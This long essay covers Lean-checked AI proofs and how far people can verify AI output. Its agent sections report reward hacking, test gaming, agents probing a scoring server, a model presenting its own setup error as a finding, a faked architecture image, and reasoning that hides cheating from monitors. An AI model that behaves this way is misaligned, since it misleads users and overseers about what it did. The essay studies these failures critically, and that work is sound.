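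Blanc and colleagues explain how the proof works, which a Lean certificate does not. For each input, the proof assigns every bit a weight, chosen so that flipping any group of bits changes p by no more than their combined weight. The proof uses p's low degree only once, to show that each input's total weight is small. The central inequality then shows that if these totals are small, some bit must be influential. Blanc and colleagues point out that the inequality has to use the average total, because the proof turns p into a yes-or-no function by choosing a threshold, and inputs close to the threshold then have extremely large totals. A version based on the highest total would fail at that step.

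Other researchers built on the proof just as quickly. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder had spent four months on a different approach with help from ChatGPT, but lacked one part of the proof, which a special case of Turturean's central inequality supplied. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a bound for yes-or-no problems that grows with the sixth power of the number of quantum looks instead of the eighth, but its version of the theorem about polynomials is weaker than Turturean's.

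According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct, and mentioned both the Lean formalization and the experts' explanation. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson (2019) had welcomed an earlier attempt, a 19-page proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein that looked "very approachable and clear", and planned to work through every step. Keller and Klein later withdrew it. A readable proof is easier to check but can still be wrong, and in 2019 the only way to find out was for someone to read it carefully enough.

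### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function, closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a short note and the Lean code, which fills 175,187 files, but no conventional paper.

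Alpöge and Claude worked on their proof of the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, and Lean's developers and users certified it in a day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that they compiled every file and confirmed that the proof relied on no extra assumptions. Several independently written checkers then checked the reasoning. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes a joint statement in which the organisations behind Lean and its main library said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

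Mathematicians understand much less of this proof than of Turturean's. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, but Claude got ahead of him in the final stages, and he does not yet understand every argument. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that no human fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

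Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, found the ideas very unfamiliar at first glance. He had seen mostly known ideas in an AI proof of a weaker result that OpenAI announced in October. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months studying Alpöge's proof. They are also working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

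The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided what to do. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute wrote them "in a pre-AI era".

### What the check leaves to people

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose the definition of "a is even" in the earlier example had mistakenly been "a = k for some whole number k". Every whole number would then be even, and the theorem about sums would pass the check without establishing anything about even numbers. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that this kind of mistake produces a true theorem about something else and no error message.

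In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a complete Lean proof of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Another user looked at the code and pointed to a comment that described its zeta function as a "stub", meaning a placeholder.

Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because he did not have to write the formal statement himself. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and published it more than a year before the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's version. The same project also includes a proof of a classical theorem about prime numbers, which is some evidence that its definitions behave as mathematicians expect.

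A reader also has to find out what the proof assumes. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing step, and an author can declare any statement an axiom, even the Riemann hypothesis, and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and most proofs in ordinary mathematics need at most three standard ones. One of these lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection without saying how. Some mathematicians reject it, so a reader may still have to decide whether to accept a proof that uses only the standard axioms. Authors can also try to trick the checker, and Lean users have built a tool called Comparator to make this harder.

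Even a faithful statement may not answer the question people care about. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-certified proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict an infinite speed. The proof established one important property of the equations' solutions. The physicist Matt Strassler, whose post appears in Planet Musings (2026), recalls rumours that OpenAI had solved the equations, a larger result that would have meant understanding turbulence. The proof also relied on an assumption that some mathematicians thought the problem did not allow, and rechecking the steps could not settle that dispute.

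The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem can be misread in similar ways. It does not rule out a large quantum advantage on inputs with special structure, such as those that Shor's factoring algorithm uses. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc and colleagues cite a search problem, in which the computer must produce a solution, that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer looks than a classical one even when the data are random.

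### The four-colour theorem fifty years on

When Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, readers had to trust both a long argument checked by hand and programs written for that one problem. Readers found mistakes in the handwritten part, which Appel and Haken later corrected. Tymoczko complained that nobody could survey the proof. His complaint combined two worries, that the proof might be wrong and that it did not show why four colours are enough.

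Later work dealt with the first worry. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues found a simpler proof with 633 configurations to check, though it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Readers no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's programs, only a general-purpose checker that other people also used and tested. The proof still depends on checking hundreds of cases, and nobody has found a proof short enough to follow by hand.

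Mathematicians accept computer checks much more readily now than in 1976, when a computer's part in a proof was a reason for doubt. After OpenAI proved a theorem that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct, and he mentioned a reported Lean formalization. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the Navier-Stokes equations, published three results with Lean proofs but held back a fourth until the computer check had finished.

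People still want to understand the proofs. Maynard was excited that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

### Can people use results that nobody understands?

In the 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem*, Carter argues that AI systems may make discoveries in terms that do not match human concepts. Medicines, materials and policies have to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators, so Carter concludes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". For Carter, the main danger is that useful findings will be lost in a mass of output that no institution can read. Carter proposes new archives for AI-generated findings and separate systems to explain them.

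The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this claim because mathematicians had already proved many results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then …". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that a proof confirms all of them immediately. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x, written π(x), satisfies

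|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. On the right-hand side, π is the usual constant 3.14159…, and li(x) is a standard function that a computer can calculate. There are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the formula now gives their number with an error of less than 3.7 × 10²⁰, or about 17 correct digits. Someone who needs that number does not have to read a line of Alpöge's code.

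Carter's claim is therefore too strong if it means that people must understand how a discovery was made, but much more convincing if it means that they must understand what was discovered. Schoenfeld's formula was ready to use because people had understood the hypothesis for more than a century and had worked out its consequences. Carter's own example, metformin, fits the second reading. Doctors have prescribed the drug for decades without fully knowing how it works, but they know which patients it helps and at what dose.

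Carter could reply that these cases are unusually easy, because people chose both conjectures and wrote them down long before a machine proved them. An AI system might instead prove a theorem about objects it had defined itself. In Lean, a reader could trace those definitions back to familiar ones, but that might take a long time and would not show whether the theorem was worth having.

Some of the intermediate results in Alpöge's 17 million lines may already be in this position. Any of them could be useful elsewhere, but only after somebody finds it and works out what it means. Huffstutler and colleagues could use Turturean's inequality because he stated it in his paper in terms they knew. Human teams that formalize a large proof often start from what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a blueprint, which lists every statement and shows how they depend on one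 another. For Alpöge's proof, mathematicians are starting with the code and will have to work out the blueprint from it.

People who understand a proof can also reuse its methods. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, some with Lean certificates. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them. Strassler called most of the papers "pretty useless" in their present form, because they are long and hard to read and too few experts are available to shorten them.

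One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than known methods do. Researchers can stop looking for such algorithms without reading the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, also wanted to understand the ideas in the proof. On the first night she compared the paper to something written by a person on psychedelics.

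After a few weeks of almost full-time work with colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, Moshkovitz could explain the proof in a two-hour talk. She said its main innovation was a new way of encoding information, and pointed out two smaller techniques that others might use elsewhere. At that rate, working through all 372 results would take many years of expert time, and Strassler worries that releases of this size could soon arrive every month.

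## AI agents that pass the test without doing the task

Most of the work people give AI agents has no check as strict as a proof checker's. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The user usually looks at the finished work, such as a repaired program or a market report, perhaps runs a few tests, and decides whether to accept it.

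Developers of the chess engine Stockfish can judge it by counting wins. Someone who asks an agent for a good report on the heat pump market has not defined "good", and whatever they check will cover only part of what they wanted. The agent may also have been trained with rewards for passing automatic checks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the AI security startup Gray Swan, which says that a model rewarded for passing an automatic check "can learn to pass it without doing the task". Gaming a check, which AI researchers call reward hacking, means producing output that passes a test without achieving what the test was meant to measure.

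### A bill that doesn't add up

Suppose a company has a program that divides a restaurant bill equally. The shares sometimes add up to less than the bill, and the company asks an agent to fix this. It supplies three tests, with all amounts in cents:

- 900 among three people should give 300, 300 and 300
- 500 among two people should give 250 and 250
- 1,000 among three people should give 334, 333 and 333

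The old program rounds every share down, so it fails the third test by one cent. A correct program would hand out the leftover cents one at a time. Two incorrect programs also pass all three tests. Program A returns 334, 333 and 333 if the bill is 1,000 and there are three people, and otherwise does what the old program does. Program B adds one cent to the first share whenever the bill does not divide evenly.

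| Bill for three people | Correct shares | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 300, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 300 |
| 1,000 | 334, 333, 333 | 334, 333, 333 | 334, 333, 333 |
| 1,100 | 367, 367, 366 | 366, 366, 366 | 367, 366, 366 |
| 1,300 | 434, 433, 433 | 433, 433, 433 | 434, 433, 433 |

Dividing a bill by three leaves a remainder of zero, one or two cents, each about equally often. Program A is therefore right for about a third of three-person bills and program B for about two-thirds, although both passed every test.

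Anyone who reads program A can see that it was built around the test. Program B might be an honest mistake or might also have been built around the test, and the test results would be the same. An ordinary programmer's mistakes can occur anywhere, so the tests catch some of them. If an agent keeps revising a program until the tests pass, the only mistakes left are ones the tests miss.

The company could instead try 20 random three-person bills and check that the shares add up. Program B would have only a (2/3)²⁰ chance of passing, or about 0.03%. But a program that charged everything to the first person would always pass, since 1,100, 0 and 0 add up to 1,100. So the company also has to require that no two shares differ by more than a cent. Together the two conditions determine the shares, apart from who pays the extra cents, so a program that always meets them is correct no matter how the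 agent arrived at it. Nobody knows how to write a complete set of conditions for a good market report.

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting it, for instance by editing it or finding the expected answers. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to exploit weaknesses in the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks. The agent scored 100% on six of them without solving any tasks. This shows that the scoring was weak, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary agents exploit it. Buntz also reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

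An agent can also game a test without altering it. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a public program might look up the fix its developers later published. The repaired program would work, but the result would be little evidence of how the agent would do on a bug that nobody had fixed yet.

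### How often agents game their checks

Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that compares how AI models behave as agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tasks least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both did so in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but the partnership does not seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor, since Nvidia's models were among those that gamed tasks most often.

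Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to 0% because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. An agent that met 100 chances like those in the scenarios every working day would cheat about four times a week at a rate of 0.8%, and more than 300 times a week at 62.8%. The tracker's rates do not show how many such chances ordinary work offers.

Another benchmark, CheatBench, gives much higher figures. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, uses it to measure how often models take forbidden or dishonest shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Grok was at 78%. Opus 5.5 cheated more than twice as often as it did in Gray Swan's scenarios, which is a reason to treat any such rate as specific to the situations tested. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench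 author, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce the problem.

Someone deciding whether to accept a result needs to know what share of *passing* results are fake, and this depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose an agent games five of every 100 tasks. If the tasks are easy and it properly solves 90, one pass in 19 is fake. If the tasks are hard and it properly solves only five, half of its passes are fake. A user therefore has most reason to doubt success on the hardest tasks, where it would be most impressive. Britain's AI Security Institute notes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may appear to have a capability when it has only exploited the task or its surroundings.

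### Nine Claudes and a research problem

In an experiment at Anthropic, AI agents gamed the test but also made what looks like real progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

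The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (W − T) / (C − T)

T is the weak teacher's accuracy, W is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak teacher, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. For example, if T were 60% and C were 80%, W would be 64.6% at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at a PGR of 0.97.

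Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine Claudes could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. By changing one prediction and resubmitting, they could see whether the score went up or down, which revealed the correct answer to that question. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In other cases, an agent trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and built on it. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

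The agents found other shortcuts on mathematics and programming tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. Another agent had to train a model to judge whether programs were correct, but ran the programs instead. That is a sensible way to check a program, but it doesn't show how a weak teacher can train a strong student. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and they disqualified the entries they caught.

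The best remaining method does not look like a trick. It scored 0.94 on the mathematics tasks and 0.47 on the programming tasks, and the programming score was still about twice the human result. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on the programming tasks.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. According to Anthropic's summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it had scored 0.78, not 0.97. The method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's preferences, and Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences badly, by making the model choose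 A or B without reasoning first.

A score of 0.78 on small models was a poor guide to how the method would perform on a large one, though one trial of one method is weak evidence against the agents' work as a whole. This could happen without cheating, because the agents had optimised for two particular models and one set of data, much as a trader can fit a rule to one stretch of market history. Testing on somewhat different data is the usual precaution, but it would not always have helped, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and programming passed that test too.

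Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for faults such as deception and flattery. If an agent can game one of those benchmarks, the model it trains could score higher on honesty without being more honest.

### Grading the work by hand

One alternative to a partial test is to have an expert examine the whole result. The research group Epoch AI did this with its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each output against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts that as failure because it would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it.

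In a small research experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check would probably have found a complete report with correctly calculated percentages. To see that the finding was worthless, a reader had to ask why so many runs had no answer.

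Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Its benchmark index, which combines the results of many automatically scored tests, put Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, a gap that the index did not show. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the gap might be different for another employer.

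GPT-6.2 Astra also has the lowest rate of gaming in Gray Swan's tracker. An agent can do poor work without cheating, and the line between the two is not always clear. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but scenarios with an obvious loophole could easily miss this kind of gaming.

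Hand grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried having another model grade the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human graders in mid-2026 accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects as at least as good as a professional's, while the AI judge accepted almost three times as many. The judge did rank the models in the right order, so it could help somebody choose between them, but it was too lenient to decide whether to accept a piece of work.

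In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while the 3D model was flawed. A grader could discover this only by inspecting the 3D model in the right software. Current agents are particularly bad at operating such software, so an AI judge tends to share the weakness of the agent it judges.

### Does the displayed reasoning help?

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If that text were a complete record of the internal reasoning, a user could search it for signs of gaming. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it is complete. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer, presumably because of the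 hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

The study also trained a model in six settings, using questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to take the reward in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

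That same year, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, objected that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When its researchers used hints that required a long calculation, the model almost always wrote out the calculation. This suggests that displayed reasoning is most informative about actions too complicated to plan without it. Adding a special case for one test, as in program A, takes very little planning.

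Finding nothing suspicious in an agent's text is more reassuring the more often the agent mentions its shortcuts, and the difference can be large. Suppose an agent games 100 of 1,000 runs and mentions it in 25 of them. Of the 975 runs with nothing suspicious in the text, 75 are still gamed, so reading the text lowers the chance that an unflagged run was gamed only from 10% to 7.7%. If the agent mentioned it in 95 of the 100 gamed runs, that chance would fall to about 0.6%. In either case, an admission is good evidence that the run was gamed.

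In July 2026 AISI published tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises, in which an agent has to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs and rarely admitted or flagged it in their displayed reasoning.

Developers can accidentally make cheating harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a second model detected much more cheating when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. When the researchers penalised the agent for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and continued to cheat. Mazeika told IT Brew that models may now be learning to evade monitors during training, which he said was mainly a theoretical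 problem until recently.

### Plans that people cannot check by looking

In the examples so far, the people checking the work could recognise a bad result if they looked closely enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that this will stop being true of systems far more capable than people. People could read every step of such a system's plan and still not know what would happen, because the system would consider options that no person would think of, and the plan would take effect in a world that people only partly understand. A system trying to get its plan approved could also choose one that looked good to the people checking it. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan is both powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before they carry it out.

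One of his illustrations is an air conditioner. Someone in the Middle Ages could follow the complete design and build the machine without understanding why cold air would come out, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then. That person also could not have told a working design from a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky's confidence in Kasparov depended on knowing that Kasparov was trying to win. An AI agent's goal is uncertain if it may have learned to satisfy checks instead of doing the task. A record of good results does not resolve this uncertainty, because an agent aiming only at approval would have the same record as long as people could recognise bad work.

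The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2022 that in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. The nine Claudes' work partly supports him, since Wen and colleagues say they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect this to change if developers reward only results, which could lead to what Anthropic calls "alien science". They suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

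People can also check a large result in parts, as the company could with its two conditions on the bill. How well this works depends on how reliable each check is. If a plan has 100 parts and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound after checking, the chance that all are sound is only 37%. People can rely on a proof with millions of steps because they can check each step with practical certainty. Parts that are harmless separately can also cause harm together, as happened at Knight Capital when a new switch turned on an old function.

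Another approach is to question the system from outside. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, argue on Warwick Business School's website that people already do this with one another. Nobody can inspect a colleague's brain, and psychologists have found that people often invent plausible reasons for what they did. Chater and Myers therefore recommend questioning an AI system as a good interviewer would, by asking how its answer would change if an assumption changed, comparing its answers to related questions, and confronting it with contradictions.

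This works best when somebody can compare the answers with facts. The company could ask the agent what its program returns for 1,100 cents divided among three people, and then run the program. An agent that had written program A would have to admit the fault or give an answer that the company could immediately disprove. Nobody can run a test like this when the question is whether a ten-year plan is safe. Chater and Myers accept that a capable system might pass every check and still be unreliable or be deceiving its questioners.

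A system might also teach its users enough to judge its work. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want models to work out what a user already knows and explain new ideas step by step, as a tutor would. They imagine extending the experiment in which grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas, using a model that could answer the players' questions and choose puzzles just beyond their ability. Such a model would address the problem of Yudkowsky's medieval reader by teaching the physics before showing the design.

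A problem with this approach is that people have to trust the model teaching them. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach suits deceptive models poorly, and they recommend methods that examine a model's internals when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by changing something inside a model while it explains itself and checking whether its explanation still fits. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanation consistent with changes the researchers could see.

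Yudkowsky proposed studying the problem with human chess players. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three experts, two of whom are secretly trying to make the player lose. Volunteers on the discussion site LessWrong began playing these games, called Deception Chess, in 2023. If the weak player does better with the experts' advice than alone, a person can get some benefit from expert advice without knowing which experts to trust.

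The player has to judge the arguments rather than take a vote, because most of the advisers are liars. An honest adviser can expose some lies by showing a short sequence of moves that loses a piece, which even a weak player can follow. It is much harder to expose a liar who recommends a slightly worse plan whose drawbacks appear 20 moves later. A few games among volunteers cannot establish how often the honest adviser wins the player over, and the gap between a club player and an expert is small compared with the one Yudkowsky has in mind. A chess player who trusted the wrong adviser can also play again, which is not possible in the situation he describes.

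## Whether an outcome probability explains anything

Suppose a chess engine gives move A an expected score of 62% and move B 55%, and chooses A. A player asks why and gets the answer "because A scores 62%". Whether that is a good answer depends on whether the player wants to know why the engine chose A, why the player should choose it too, or why A is the better move.

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about the closely related question of whether a probability can explain an event, such as a patient's recovery or an atom's decay. In chess, the corresponding event is the result of a game. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that no games end in a draw, so a player who chooses A has a 62% chance of winning. The main theories differ on whether the 62% would explain a win, but much less on the player's three questions.

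### Explaining an event by showing that it was likely

One old idea is that to explain an event is to show that people should have expected it. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, applies this idea to probabilities and calls the result inductive-statistical explanation. For example, a patient with a streptococcal infection takes penicillin, almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, and so a quick recovery was very likely. The general form is:

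- cases of type F have outcome G with probability r
- this is a case of type F
- therefore, with probability r, this case has outcome G

Hempel accepts such an argument as an explanation only if r is close to 1, though he sets no single minimum. A chance of 62% is too low, so on this theory the number would not explain a win or a loss after A.

Even a high probability may not explain an outcome. In Hempel's example, Jones has caught the malaria parasite, and 90% of people who catch it fall ill. He also carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene, and 95% of carriers do not fall ill. Whether Jones fell ill or stayed well, one of these true figures would seem to explain it. Hempel thought that knowledge which could explain either outcome so easily did not really explain anything.

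His solution was the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, a probability can explain a case only if nothing else known about the case would put it in a narrower group with a different probability. Among people who have the parasite and also carry the gene, 95% stay well. This disqualifies the 90% figure, and the 95% figure explains Jones's good health.

An engine's 62% would often fail this requirement. Suppose the player knows that the opponent has studied the position after A at home, and that players win only 45% of such games against opponents who have studied it. The relevant figure is then 45%, although the engine still displays 62%.

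In *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, Jeffrey (1969) objected to the demand that an explanation give its outcome a high probability. He thought that people can understand a chance result by understanding the process that produced it, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". He made an exception for results so likely that anyone making a decision could treat them as certain.

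Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, supports Jeffrey's objection with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's theory, we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. Nor could we explain why it stopped at any particular red stop, since each has a chance of only 1%, even though it had to stop somewhere. Railton then uses the example to argue against Jeffrey's exception for nearly certain results. If understanding the process is what matters, these results should not need a different kind of explanation from unlikely ones.

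On Jeffrey's view, the same description of how games from that position tend to go would explain both a win and a loss after A. The 62% would be part of that description, but a player who knew only the number would not understand the process.

### Factors that change the odds

An argument can also make an event look likely by citing something irrelevant. *Statistical Explanation* (Salmon, 1971) gives the example of a man who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, but not because of the pills.

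Salmon concluded that an explanation should cite whatever changes the probability. Within a group A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A)

To explain why a member of the group had the outcome, one divides the group by every relevant factor until no further division changes the probabilities, then states the probability in each subgroup and which subgroup the member belongs to. The probability in that subgroup can be high or low.

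The standard example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis that damages the brain. Only people with untreated latent syphilis get it, but most of them do not. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have untreated syphilis, and 25 of them develop paresis. The probability of paresis is 0.25% for the town as a whole and 25% for people with untreated syphilis. Because the second figure is 100 times the first, syphilis helps to explain a patient's paresis on Salmon's theory, but not on Hempel's, where 25% is too low.

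Salmon thought a fact could explain an outcome even if it lowered the outcome's probability. He imagined a game with two biased pennies, each used for half of the tosses. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the overall chance of heads is 50%. If the second penny lands heads, mentioning which penny it was lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 10%, but Salmon still counted this as an explanation. He thought that improbable events happen with a certain frequency and that sometimes there is nothing more to say about them.

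A harder problem for the theory is that symptoms are statistically relevant too. A storm is much more likely when the barometer is falling, but the falling barometer does not cause the storm. The following invented record of 1,000 days shows how Salmon dealt with this.

| Air pressure in the region | Barometer in the house | Days | Stormy days | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | 190 | 133 | 70% |
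| Falls | Does not fall | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Steady | Falls | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Steady | Does not fall | 780 | 39 | 5% |
| All days | | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |

The barometer falls on 210 days, of which 134 are stormy, so a falling barometer raises the chance of a storm from 18% to about 64%. But whatever the barometer does, the chance is 70% on days when the pressure falls and 5% on days when the pressure is steady. Once we know the pressure, the barometer tells us nothing more about the chance of a storm. The pressure still matters once we know the barometer has fallen, because the chance on those days is 70% or 5% depending on the pressure. Salmon says that the pressure "screens off" the barometer, and he includes only the pressure in the explanation.

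An engine's win probability is like the barometer reading. If many pairs of players who cannot see the engine reach the same position, the probability is the same in all their games, so the probability adds nothing to what the position already determines. But if players won exactly 62% of games from every position the engine rated at 62%, knowing the position would add nothing to the probability either, so neither would screen off the other. A barometer that never failed would raise the same problem, so the screening-off test works least well for the most accurate instruments.

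The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* concludes that statistical relevance leaves many questions about causes open. For example, the same statistics can fit both a chain of causes and a single cause with two effects. Salmon himself later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms.

The choice between A and B is a relevant factor, though a weak one. Salmon measures how informative a division is by taking four times the average squared difference between the subgroups' probabilities and the overall one. For the two pennies, this is 4 × 0.4² = 0.64. If players choose A and B equally often, the overall chance of winning is 58.5%, and dividing the games by move gives 4 × 0.035² = 0.0049. A division that predicted every result correctly would score about 0.97, so the results depend almost entirely on factors other than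 this choice.

### Mechanisms and interventions

Railton thought that even falling pressure explains a storm poorly unless someone can say how it makes the weather worse. His main example is the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus. These nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance of a particular one decaying in the next year is about one in 6.5 billion. A nucleus decays when a particle escapes through an energy barrier. According to classical physics, the barrier is about six times too high for the particle to escape, but quantum mechanics allows the escape and gives its probability.

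For Railton, physicists explain the decay by deriving its probability from their theory of the mechanism, applying that probability to this nucleus, and adding that the nucleus did decay. This explanation does not show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it. Railton thinks it would be a mistake to ask for more, because if something determined which result happened, the result would not be a matter of chance.

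The mechanism behind A's 62% would be how the move leads to wins, such as through the threats it creates and the mistakes opponents make in response. "A scores 62%" gives the probability but omits the mechanism, which Railton considered essential.

Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, argues that a probability never explains an individual event. He thinks an explanation must identify something the event depended on, meaning that intervening to change it would have changed the event. A barometer reading fails this test for a storm, because pushing the needle down does not bring one on. A probability fails too. If a radium atom decays, we cannot say that it would have stayed intact had its chance of decaying been lower, because atoms with a lower chance sometimes decay too.

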